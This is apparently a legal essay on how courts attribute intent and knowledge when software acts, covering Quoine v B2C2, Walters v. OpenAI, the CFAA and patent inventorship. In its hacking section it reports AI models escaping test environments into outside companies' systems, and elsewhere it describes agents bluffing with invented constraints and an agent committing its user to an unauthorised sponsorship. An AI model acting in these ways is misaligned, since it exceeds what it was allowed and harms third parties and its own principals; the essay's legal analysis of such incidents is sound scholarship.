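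That price came from B2C2, an English trading company. B2C2's software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its director Maxime Boonen, who wrote nearly all of the software, had foreseen that the exchange might have no usable orders, so he had given the program a fallback, or "deep price", of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The going rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. The trades number 13 in the majority judgment and seven in the dissent. The exchange's software also failed to check whether the customers could pay, and sold some 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of one of them, Pulsar, which had about 13.5.

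At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades that day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's conditions that made a completed order irreversible. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. It said the two customers had believed they were buying at near the market price, and that B2C2 knew or should have known they were wrong. The judges assumed, without deciding, that Quoine could rely on its customers' mistake.

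### What the programmer had to know

Singapore law has two versions of unilateral mistake. At common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. Equity, a separate body of rules developed to prevent unfair results, allows the mistaken party to cancel the contract if the other behaved unconscionably and had constructive knowledge of the mistake, meaning that a reasonable person in the same position would have known of it. English courts have doubted whether the equitable version exists.

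Both versions were hard to apply because nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while the programs were making them. The trial judge dealt with this by comparing trading software to a kitchen blender. When a blender runs, the relevant intention is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and turns it on. Trading software runs long after anybody has touched it, so he looked at the intention of the programmer, who had made it work as it did.

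Four of the five appeal judges agreed. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, who wrote for them, set out a two-part test. The programmer must have known, or should have known, that the offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and must have been acting to take advantage of such a mistake. The relevant period runs from the writing of the program to the contract, and what the person running the program learns in that time also counts. A trader who discovers that a competitor's system has broken, and leaves a program running to profit from it, therefore cannot rely on having written the code innocently.

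Menon was partly answering critics of the trial judgment. The law professors Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had pointed out that someone who does not know a contract is being made cannot know of the other party's mistake. If the doctrine required actual knowledge at that moment, trading by algorithm would give complete protection against it, which they thought "cannot be correct". But they also considered it unrealistic to expect a programmer to know about a future mistake. Nik Yeo and Joseph Farmer had also noted that the programmer's state of mind comes before the trade, and suggested that it might be treated as continuing until then. Menon replied that a programmer needs to foresee only the type of mistake, not its details.

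Boonen had not foreseen even the type of mistake that occurred. He had set the deep price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. He had lowered it from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and thought it unlikely that anybody would pay it. The trial judge called his choice of price opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority saw no reason to disagree. Boonen could have known of the mistake only by foreseeing "a perfect storm of events" that began with Quoine's forgotten update.

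The majority could have rejected the common-law defence without discussing Boonen's knowledge. It held that the customers had made no mistake about a term of the contract, because both programs had produced exactly the prices they were set up to produce. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. In an English case the majority cited, a company settled a claim for shipping delays believing that a vessel had finished unloading 11 days earlier than it had. The other side noticed the error and kept quiet, but the settlement was still binding. The test of the programmer's knowledge mattered only because the judges left open whether equity might help with a wider range of mistakes. Later courts are likely to follow the test anyway, since four senior judges worked it out carefully and there is little other authority.

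The test's weakness lies in the words "only ever". Boonen could defeat the claim by having in mind some conceivable event, however remote, that would lead a sane person to pay 10 bitcoin for an ether. He described the deep price as a safeguard for when "the unfathomable actually crystallises". Under this test, a programmer who thinks vaguely about rare events is better off than one who works out what would cause them.

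### Lord Mance's dissent

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, was a retired UK Supreme Court judge sitting in Singapore as an international judge. He agreed that there was no mistake about a term and that the defence failed at common law, but he would have let Quoine cancel the trades in equity. He thought a court should ask whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have realised at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. To him the answer was "doubly obvious", because Boonen had realised it as soon as he saw the trades.

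Mance mainly criticised the majority for judging the contract in advance and in the abstract. A buyer who knows what goods normally cost can tell that a seller who quoted a price per pound meant per piece. When Boonen wrote his program, he could not have had that information about the night of 19 April 2017. A test confined to what he foresaw therefore leaves out the evidence that usually shows whether a price is a mistake. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He added that the same thing could happen without any carelessness, for instance if a mouse ate the cable carrying the outside prices.

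The majority considered it artificial to imagine human traders in a market that had none. The parties had agreed to be bound by trades they would not see beforehand. If a court examined the price afterwards, it would give one of them a right of review it had not bargained for.

This argument has some force, because in ordinary dealings a buyer who learns the morning after a sale that the seller made a mistake can usually keep the bargain, and Boonen's email also came after the trades. Exchanges also need trades to be final. Before Quoine cancelled the trades, B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance would have allowed cancellation only where it did not harm outsiders like those buyers, and nobody had argued that their purchases prevented it.

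On the narrower question of knowledge, though, Mance has the better argument. The morning-after buyer had looked at the offer and honestly missed the error, whereas B2C2 had arranged for nobody to look. If a human employee would have recognised the mistake, it is odd for the company to be better off because it replaced the employee with a program. His test is also less unusual than the majority suggested. The German court in the "still unknown" airline case asked how a human recipient would have understood a message that only a computer had read, and judges apply the objective theory of contract in much the same way. *Algorithmic Contracts*, a commentary published by the Singapore Law Review, notes that the timing of the mistake is irrelevant on Mance's approach, which removes the puzzle Low and Mik identified.

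### A trading model that learned its strategy from data

The majority limited its test to deterministic programs, but it used "deterministic" in two senses. In the first, the same input always produces the same output. In the second, the program does just what its programmer told it to do and cannot develop responses of its own. Boonen's software was deterministic in both senses. A trained neural network can be deterministic in the first sense even though nobody decided what it should do in any given situation. The majority examined the programmer's mind because the output can be traced back to it, and that reasoning depends on the second sense.

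The trial judge expected the law on knowledge to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said "to have a mind of its own".

A hypothetical trading firm trains a model on five years of exchange records and rewards it for profit. A few times in those records, when there were almost no orders on the exchange, a seller asked for an absurd price and got it because the buyer's faulty program bought at any price. The model learns to offer to sell at 250 times the market rate whenever there are few orders. Nobody at the firm chose that price or knows about the strategy. The model later sells 300 ether to a buyer whose price feed has failed.

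Under the majority's test, the firm would probably keep the money. The engineer who trained the model did not know that it would make such an offer, so she had no view on who might accept it. The buyer could argue that she ought to have known, since a careful engineer would have tested how the model behaved in an empty market. But that proves only constructive knowledge, and the buyer would also have to show that she was acting to take advantage of other people's mistakes, which is difficult if she was unaware that the model did so. The firm is therefore at least as safe as Boonen, whom the trial judge cleared because he had not designed his software to exploit errors, even though the firm's software does exploit them.

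The position changes if an employee reads the trading records, sees that the model has made three such sales, and leaves it running. She now knows what the model does and whom it profits from, and the majority's test covers knowledge gained before the next contract. The firm's liability would then depend on whether anybody had read the records, which gives the firm a reason not to read them. The Singapore Court of Appeal treats wilful blindness, or shutting one's eyes to the obvious, as actual knowledge, so a manager would gain nothing by ordering staff not to look. But a firm whose staff had merely neglected to read the records would probably still benefit from not knowing.

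Mance's test leads to the same result as it did for Boonen's program. A reasonable trader who saw ether selling at 250 times the market rate, with no news to explain it, would recognise an error whether a person chose the price or a model learned it. The test becomes less reliable when the gap is smaller. If the model sells at 40% above the market price a few minutes before every other exchange catches up, a human trader might call the sale an obvious mistake when it was a good forecast. Courts applying Mance's approach to trained models would have to limit it to prices that no forecast could justify.

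Both tests also assume that a court can easily identify the right person. Boonen had both written the program and run the company that used it. But a firm might rent its model from a developer whose engineers have noticed the strategy and told nobody. The majority referred to the knowledge of "a programmer or the person running the algorithm" without saying what happens when only one of them knows. The firm is the party to the contract, and attributing the knowledge of another company's engineers to it seems harsh when they were not acting for it. The buyer's loss is the same either way, and on Mance's test the engineers' knowledge would not matter.

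### What a developer must know before a chatbot defames someone

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT told him that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of defrauding the group and embezzling its money. In fact, Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. He sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. OpenAI first argued that ChatGPT was a tool and not a publisher, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host*. The court let the case continue without giving reasons, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* recounts, so it did not rule on that argument.

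On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds. The first was that nobody in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact. He knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, he had seen its warnings, and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data. Within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was invented. The second was that Walters had suffered no harm, which he admitted when OpenAI's lawyers questioned him. The third was that OpenAI was not at fault, which required Cason to decide what it should have known or done.

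An ordinary claimant would have to show at least negligence. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing it would produce false statements. Cason answered that a publisher is not negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Otherwise, she reasoned, OpenAI would be strictly liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done to prevent errors, but he had none, according to the passages of the order quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025).

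A better-prepared claimant might still succeed, for example with expert testimony that other developers' chatbots check a source before repeating an accusation of crime, and that OpenAI could have done the same cheaply. Goldman points out that a comparison with industry practice favours OpenAI because it is large enough to set the standard by which a court would judge it. Smaller developers could find the same test harder to meet.

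Cason also held that Walters was a public figure and so had to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. In a case against a newspaper, lawyers can question the reporter and the editor about what they believed when they printed the story. Nobody at OpenAI had seen the sentence about Walters, so nobody there had any belief about it. Cason relied instead on the company's general efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them. OpenAI's expert called these efforts industry-leading, and Walters offered nothing to contradict him.

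That evidence concerns general precautions, which is a slightly different matter from whether anyone knew that a particular statement was false. A newspaper with an excellent fact-checking department can still knowingly print a lie, and its usual care would be no defence. For a sentence that no employee has read, general care may be the best evidence available, and a company that made no effort to prevent false accusations might well be reckless. But Goldman reads the order as implying that precautions against errors always rule out actual malice, which would go too far. If Walters had written to OpenAI to correct the story and ChatGPT had kept telling people that he was an embezzler, someone at the company would have known that this particular statement was false, much as the employee who read the trading records knew what the model was doing. Walters never asked for a correction, and according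 to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), this also barred him from claiming punitive damages under Georgia law.

Walters had objected to the weight OpenAI put on its warnings. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), his lawyers compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who begins by saying that the story may not be true. The comparison is fair because a gossip's listeners often believe the story anyway. Cason's ruling depended heavily on the fact that Riehl did not believe the statement about Walters. But an employer might see the warnings, read that a job applicant stole from her last company, believe it and quietly reject her. The order is weak authority for a case like hers, because it is a trial judge's decision and Walters admitted that he had lost nothing.

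German courts can avoid the question of fault when the claimant wants only to stop a false statement. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely stated on the social network X that the campaign group Campact lived on taxpayers' money. The court treated the statement as xAI's own. The Kiel Regional Court had reached a similar result in 2024 against the operator of a business directory, whose software wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. The operator argued that the process was fully automatic, but the court held it responsible because it had chosen to publish that way.

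In German law a person can obtain an order to stop a false statement without proving that the defendant was careless or knew it was false. Fault matters if the person also wants damages. American judges rarely order anyone to stop speaking, so claimants there normally sue for damages and have to prove fault from the start. Much of the contrast between Hamburg and Georgia therefore comes from what the claimants asked for. The Hamburg order does not show that the judges thought xAI knew something about Campact that OpenAI did not know about Walters.

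### Break-ins that no human intended

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the customer meant to visit Amazon, but in incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, no human appears to have intended the visits.

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with some of their safeguards reduced, when the models got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. It blamed a configuration error that had left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed. Meta and Google later reported similar incidents (ABC News, *Autonomous AI hacks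 raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, 2026).

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) observes that the same acts would have been a crime under the CFAA, the American hacking statute, if a person had knowingly done them. The main offences all require that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or knowingly sent code to damage one. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes hacking law as assuming that a human intended the break-in. By August, no court had ruled on how to measure intent when an AI system caused a break-in.

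A prosecutor would have trouble finding a defendant with that intent. The models cannot be defendants because they are not legal persons. The employees who ran the tests meant the models to break into computers, but only those that belonged to the test. A company's intent normally comes from the people who act for it, so if none of them meant to enter an outsider's system, there is no such intent to attribute to the company. Combining what different departments knew, as the court did with State Farm's staff, might show that the company as a whole had enough information to see the danger, but not that it intended the result.

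Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think that prosecutors still have a plausible case under the CFAA's recklessness provision. They argue that a company that disables safeguards on a capable hacking model, and leaves it some connection to the outside world, may be consciously ignoring a risk. But the provision punishes a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby "recklessly causes damage". Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must still be intentional, and their argument assumes that intent when it is missing.

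Neither of their two precedents involved software that entered a system nobody had aimed it at. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeal court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers and did damage without further direction from him. He had not meant to cause the damage, but he had written the program to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a judge allowed a claim to go ahead against a carmaker whose remote software update had damaged a customer's car. Porsche had meant to send the update to the car. Both cases show that a defendant can be liable for unintended consequences of an intended entry.

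The lawyers' case would be stronger if employees had known that a break-in was practically certain, because courts often treat people as intending what they know is bound to happen. Wilful blindness could also matter, as Just Security notes in discussing how prosecutors prove state of mind. If someone at either company had suspected during the test that a model was inside a stranger's system and had chosen not to check, a jury could treat that person as having known. The public accounts suggest instead that people misjudged how well they had sealed off the tests, which looks more like carelessness, or at worst recklessness.

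Some commentators were less troubled by the question. Above the Law, a legal news site, stressed how broad the CFAA is. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, by a blogger who writes as seldo, went through the elements of the offence and found most of them present. OpenAI's models had used stolen credentials and obtained information, and Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and hire outside investigators. The rebuilding and the investigation would help Hugging Face prove that it lost money, but they don't show who acted on purpose.

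Law enforcement has been cautious. An executive order of June 2026 tells the Attorney General to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI, but it refers to people who use AI to break the law. In September, FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that the bureau would pursue those who build models in order to commit crimes. Legal experts told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that any criminal case would face an extremely high burden. Prosecutors had brought no charges by mid-October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026).

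Suing under the CFAA does not avoid the problem, because a victim can claim only for a loss caused by a violation of the Act and so must prove the same intent. Hugging Face's chief executive said at the end of July that the company would not take legal action for the time being, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). By late September, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026). A claimant in negligence would need to show that the company took too little care over the test, but not that anybody meant to break in.

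Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to someone who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked, knowing that the tiger could hurt someone but not wanting it to. The comparison is a persuasive argument for making developers pay compensation. It is a poor argument for convicting them under the CFAA as it stands, because the tiger's owner did not cause the harm deliberately.

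Legislators could close the gap by changing the state of mind the offence requires. Mills reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to those who operate AI agents. In the UK, where the main hacking statute dates from 1990, Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the possibility of an offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do serious harm. With a recklessness offence, a court would examine what the people who approved the test knew about the risk and why they went ahead, and would no longer have to find someone who wanted the model to enter a stranger's computer.

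There would often be good evidence of whether a company was reckless. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write down each decision to reduce a safeguard, the risks they considered and who approved it, because such a record can help defend against a charge of recklessness. If the company went ahead despite a clear warning, the same record would help the prosecution.

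## The theories of agency behind the decisions, compared

No judge in these cases treated a machine as a legal person. Even Justice Beach, who thought a machine could be an inventor, held that it could not own a patent. The law firm Baker Botts' *AI as a Tool, not a Legal Actor* finds that recent decisions across intellectual property law likewise consistently treat AI as a tool. But patent, contract and tort law each have their own working theory of what the people around the machine must have thought or done.

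### Four working theories

Patent law treats agency as a matter of status. Only a human being can be an inventor, and in the US that person must have had the complete idea. A company can acquire an employee's invention but cannot conceive one itself. There is therefore no obvious way to treat a machine's idea as its user's.

Contract law relies on attribution. In *Thornton*, *State Farm* and the German airline case, the judges treated a machine's output as the conduct of the company that used it. Under this theory, the only human decision required is the decision to use the machine, and nobody has to consider the particular deal.

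The majority in *Quoine* looked to the programmer's knowledge, because the defence of mistake depends on what somebody knew. On this theory, a program's behaviour is the delayed result of a person's thinking, so a judge can examine that thinking. Judge Cason did something similar in *Walters v. OpenAI* when she considered the precautions the company had taken against false statements in general.

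Courts have needed the least theory in tort cases. In *Brouse* and *Benavides*, the issue was who controlled a danger and whether they had managed it properly. An autopilot matters in these cases much as a boiler or a dog would, because it can hurt people if those in charge of it are careless.

| Field | Question the court asks | Whose mind matters | At what time | What follows if no human qualifies |
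|---|---|---|---|---|
| US patent law | Did a human being conceive the invention? | The inventor's actual mind | When the idea became complete | No valid patent, even for a new and useful invention |
| Contract formation | Whose conduct was the output, and how would a reasonable recipient understand it? | Nobody's actual mind; the standard is a reasonable recipient | When the message arrives | The contract can still bind whoever deployed the software |
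| Mistake in contract (*Quoine* majority) | Did someone know, or should they have known, that only a mistaken party would accept, and did they mean to exploit that? | The programmer's, or that of the person running the program | From the writing of the program to the contract | The defence fails and the bargain stands |
| Tort (negligence and product defects) | Who controlled the risk, and was their care or design good enough? | Usually nobody's actual mind; the standard is reasonable care or a reasonably safe design | When someone designed, sold or supervised the system | The victim bears the loss, unless liability is strict |

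The absence of a human thought hurts different parties in different areas of law. It can deprive a company of a patent, but it let B2C2 keep its profit in a contract dispute, and in tort it can leave an injured person without compensation. Hacking prosecutions and defamation claims by public figures resemble the contract cases on mistake, because they fail if nobody had the required state of mind.

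### The charge of inconsistency

The chemist in the earlier example typed only that she wanted an additive to stop steel from rusting in seawater. Suppose that the system chooses a compound and orders a drum of solvent from a supplier, and that its robotic laboratory releases fumes that make a neighbour ill. Under US law the chemist is probably not the inventor, because she never had the idea for the compound. Her employer will probably have to pay for the solvent and may have to compensate the neighbour. The employer could fairly complain that the law treats its system as too independent when the company wants a patent, but as a mere tool when others claim money from the company.

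Set out in steps, the complaint is this:

1. The same system, acting with the same independence, chose the compound, ordered the solvent and ran the laboratory.
2. The chemist is not the inventor because the choice of compound was the system's and not hers.
3. The employer must pay the supplier and the neighbour because the system was its tool, which makes the order and the fumes the employer's own doing.
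4. If a system is a tool, everything it produces is its user's doing. If it is not a tool, nothing is.
5. The law therefore contradicts itself when it accepts both 2 and 3.

The fourth step is false even when no machine is involved, because a person can be responsible for a result without having thought of it. A decorator who carelessly knocks a tin of paint onto a stranger's coat has to pay for the coat, even though she did not design the pattern the paint made. Patent law is unusual in requiring a person to have thought of the result.

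The second and third steps are also inaccurate. The chemist fails because she did not conceive the idea herself, and she would also fail if a colleague had given her the formula. The system's independence only explains why she did not conceive it. The neighbour cannot win just by showing that the system was the employer's tool, because a negligence claim also requires proof that somebody was careless.

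Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) raise a broader worry about consistency in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* They start from the principle, which they trace to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin among others, that the law must "make sense as a whole" and not be arbitrary or ad hoc. Most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which have rights and duties, and objects, which do not. They argue that this division works best when objects are predictable and under somebody's control, and that AI systems are increasingly neither. They accept that today's copyright and liability disputes may be manageable with AI classed as an object, but they expect worse problems later, for example if people try to marry companion robots or leave them money.

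### Whether different purposes explain the difference

The usual reply to the employer is that agency serves a different purpose in each field. Contract law protects people who rely on what others appear to have agreed to. Tort law compensates victims and encourages care. Patent law determines who may stop everyone else from using an idea. The supplier and the neighbour neither chose the chemist's system nor could supervise it, so leaving them with the loss would be unfair. Nobody suffers a comparable loss if the chemist gets no patent, and the public may use the compound freely once it is known.

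This reasoning explains why the employer has to pay better than it explains why the employer gets no patent. When a human researcher invents something at work, her employer pays for the solvent she orders, is liable for the fumes she releases, and usually gets the patent. An employer that uses a machine has the same burdens but no inventor from whom to obtain the patent right. If patents exist to encourage useful research, it seems reasonable to encourage a company that buys such a system and pays to run it. The German Federal Court of Justice came closer to treating burdens and benefits alike by accepting as the inventor anyone who significantly influenced the result. The American rule may still be the right reading of the Patent Act, but the purpose of patents does not clearly require it.

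The reply is weakest for *Quoine*, where the inconsistency lies within a single transaction. The majority treated the program's offer as B2C2's own when the trade was made, but judged B2C2's knowledge by what Maxime Boonen had thought beforehand. B2C2 therefore got the sale without the knowledge that a human clerk making it would have had. The doctrine of unilateral mistake exists to stop people from taking advantage of errors, and a program can do that as effectively as a clerk. The software's user gains from the inconsistency here, so the employer's complaint that the law always favours the other side is also wrong.

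That leaves two problems. A machine's user may bear its burdens without getting its benefits, and a company can lose inconvenient knowledge by automating. Several scholars have proposed theories that would deal with one or both.

### Software as a legal agent

Samir Chopra and Laurence White made an early and influential case for treating software as a legal agent without making it a person. In *Artificial Agents* (2004), they compared five explanations of how software makes contracts, including the tool theory, the objective theory, legal agency and full personhood, and considered who would bear the loss if the software behaved erratically. Their answers largely match those for the furniture maker's order of 10,000 hinges, but Chopra and White add that an operator who has to pay may be able to recover the loss from the software's designer.

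Chopra and White concluded that contracts alone gave no sufficient reason to make software a person, and they suspected that courts would go on treating it as a tool for some time "on grounds of convenience and justice". That prediction has held up well. Their 2011 book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, extends the analysis to knowledge and tort. Reviewers concentrated on its last chapter, about personhood, and Chopra (2012) replied in *Artificial Agents and the Law* that the book's actual proposals were modest. The book proposed that software should become a legal agent first and might become a person later, once it had a rich enough place in social and economic life.

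The proposal's main attraction is that a court could treat information held by the software as its user's knowledge. If a trading model has the market price in its data and offers to sell at 250 times that price, a court could say that the firm knew the price was absurd. The court would reach roughly Lord Mance's result without having to imagine a human trader. It would still have to decide which data counts as knowledge. A price the model used to calculate its offer is a much better candidate than one in a file it never accessed.

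Treating software as an agent is difficult because agency law requires an agent to be a person. Chopra and White answered that Roman slaves were not legal persons but could make contracts for their masters. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes the claims Roman law gave creditors against the master. He was fully liable for a deal he had ordered, and liable up to the value of the fund for a deal related to a fund he had let the slave manage. The example shows that a legal system can make rules that let a non-person bind somebody else, but not that a modern court could reach the same result by interpreting rules that require an agent to be a person. Slaves were also human beings who understood what they were agreeing to, and Chopra and White conceded that the requirement that an agent be of sound mind would need adapting for software.

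Mukherjee and Chang object that Chopra and White had in mind sophisticated but predictable tools, such as a shopping website. The objection is partly fair. The 2004 paper distinguished autonomy from unpredictability, arguing that a good employee can make decisions alone and still stay within known limits. That distinction is hard to apply when the user wants to be surprised. *Complex Systems and Law* (2012), a response to the book, observes that software is often valuable because it behaves in surprising ways. If the furniture maker's purchasing agent orders brass hinges because steel ones have become expensive, the choice may look clever or erratic depending on whether the customers like brass.

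But authority depends on what the principal permitted, and a principal can permit choices it cannot predict. The objection therefore weakens Chopra and White's use of the objective theory more than their proposal about legal agents. Later writers have mostly borrowed less from agency law. Kolt uses it and the economic theory of principals and agents to identify problems with AI agents. Desai and Riedl then ask how computer scientists could solve such problems. Agency law can help with this work even if software can never be a legal agent.

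### Intent that courts assign to fit the purpose

Gervais and Nay try to cover contract, tort and criminal law with one account that separates three layers of analysis. Status concerns who has rights and duties, attribution concerns whose intent and responsibility the law will recognise, and governance covers practical arrangements such as insurance and regulation. They describe AI systems as non-personal agents, whose conduct can have legal consequences although responsibility always falls on people or companies.

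Courts would consider five factors when deciding whether to treat a system's conduct as intentional: how much initiative it takes, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. The same conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law. Gervais and Nay consider this variability desirable.

They support the first two factors with two experiments. In the first, they told an AI agent to build a web service with a login system and obstructed it with missing software, corrupted settings and similar faults. In 50 trials the agent often changed its method, sometimes including its programming language, but never its goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and always reached agreement. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints to improve their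 position, although nobody had told them to bluff.

Courts infer purpose from persistence. A man who tries three doors of a locked house probably means to get in. But in *Quoine* and the hacking incidents, the difficulty was that no human seemed to share the part of the software's goal that mattered. Nobody needed an experiment to show that the software was pursuing a goal. The experiments are more useful for an argument about recklessness that Gervais and Nay also make. Once there is good evidence that agents bluff and work around obstacles, a company that deploys them in a sensitive setting will find it harder to say it was unaware of the risk.

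The last two factors, opacity and risk, are not evidence of intent. A hospital's software is not more likely to have meant to harm a patient just because nobody can explain how it works or because the patient was vulnerable. These may be good reasons to make the hospital or the developer pay, but a legislature could do that openly through strict liability. Gervais and Nay would reply that intent in law is only a way to assign responsibility. If so, telling a judge to look for intent does little to help the judge decide whether to assign responsibility.

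In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin start from the opposite position, that current AI agents lack intentions of the human kind. They warn that rules requiring intention could create an immunity when people use AI. According to Gervais and Nay's summary, Ayres and Balkin think the law can respond either by ascribing an intention or by holding people to a standard such as reasonableness. The second approach is usually more candid. Lord Mance took it when he asked what a reasonable trader would have realised, so he did not have to pretend that the program had realised anything.

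Gervais and Nay deny that treating a machine's conduct as intentional makes it a legal person in all but name. They argue that attribution applies to one legal rule at a time, leaves responsibility with a human being or company, and gives the machine no rights. This argument is convincing, but a more serious difficulty is that one of the doctrines they rely on, an employer's liability for its employees' torts, does not fit software. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce give much the same reason for this, which is that something without legal duties cannot commit the tort for which an employer would be liable.

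O'Keefe would solve this by giving AI agents real legal duties but no rights. The alternative is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. That test works for a chatbot that lies, but less well for a system that copies itself and deals with hundreds of people at once, since no human could do the same. However, giving software duties would change its legal status, which Gervais and Nay want to avoid.

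Their account also leaves the patent problem unsolved. They accept that courts may reasonably limit words such as "individual" to human beings, and they do not propose treating a machine's ideas as its user's conception.

### When nobody can separate the contributions

Mukherjee and Chang address patents. Their *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) argues that it is often impossible in practice to say which parts of a result came from the person and which from the machine. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) develops the idea. An AI agent has fluid agency if chance affects the steps it takes, it responds to earlier exchanges with its user, and it adapts to what the user seems to want. In their example, a legal scholar has often asked her research agent about comparative constitutional law, and the agent starts adding foreign cases that she never asked for. The addition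 could be the machine's initiative or reflect her own interests, and a complete log of the conversation might not show which.

Mukherjee and Chang propose a principle of functional equivalence: if reasonable record-keeping cannot separate human from machine contributions, the law should treat them as equivalent when it allocates rights and responsibilities. They do not claim that people and machines are morally equal, and the rights would go to human beings. In patent law, the inventor would be the person who orchestrated the work, verified the result and reduced it to practice, even if the machine had the crucial idea. A chemist who tested twenty candidates would easily qualify, but one who typed a single sentence might not, because a robotic laboratory did the verifying. They acknowledge that US law would have to change first.

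This patent rule is attractive because it rewards work that people can document, but its supporters exaggerate how often courts need to trace an idea to its source. In contract, the supplier can enforce the order for solvent without knowing who thought of it. In *Benavides*, the design claim survived without an explanation of why the car had failed to brake. Even patent courts have long had to decide cases in which human contributions were entangled. Two scientists who have discussed a problem every day for a month may honestly disagree about whose idea the solution was, and a court will decide from their notebooks and testimony.

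The principle also depends on a distinction it was meant to make unnecessary. Mukherjee and Chang criticise rival rules for requiring a court to decide whether the contributions are separable, but their own principle applies only when the contributions cannot be separated, so a court would have to decide that first. Their version for copyright also depends on this distinction, since an opponent could rebut the presumption of human authorship with clear evidence that the machine had worked autonomously.

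Their tort proposals do not really follow from equivalence. They include strict liability for developers in dangerous fields, more liability for organisations that deploy AI, reduced liability for those that follow good safety practice, and compensation funds like the American one for vaccine injuries. All of these are justified by developers' and deployers' ability to control the risk in advance, which is already the main idea in tort law. Under the combined proposals, the user could also get the patent while the developer pays for the accident, which would separate benefits from burdens again.

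Mukherjee and Chang's later paper takes a more conventional approach to fault. It would treat a system's pursuit of goals as evidence of intent by the people behind it, its predictions as evidence of their foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of their standard of care. A diagram of causes would then help a court divide the blame among developers, deployers and users. In their example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the system creates further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. A court could examine whether the developer had built in any check on copying and what the user had allowed. This is a sensible way to look for fault, but the more often it succeeds, the fewer cases there will be in which contributions can't be separated.

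## How the doctrines would handle more autonomous agents

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the evaluation group METR, found that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed the length of task that leading models can complete doubling every four months, but the models remain weaker where success depends on judgment. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's and Google's own data to argue that agents inside those companies manage far shorter tasks than extrapolations from METR's results suggest.

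Even on Naam's reading, an agent can make a long series of choices before anybody looks at the result. Most systems courts have dealt with did one thing, such as issuing a ticket or steering within a lane. Four cases show where the existing rules work for more independent agents and where they start to fail.

### An agent that exceeds its instructions

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts an incident the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

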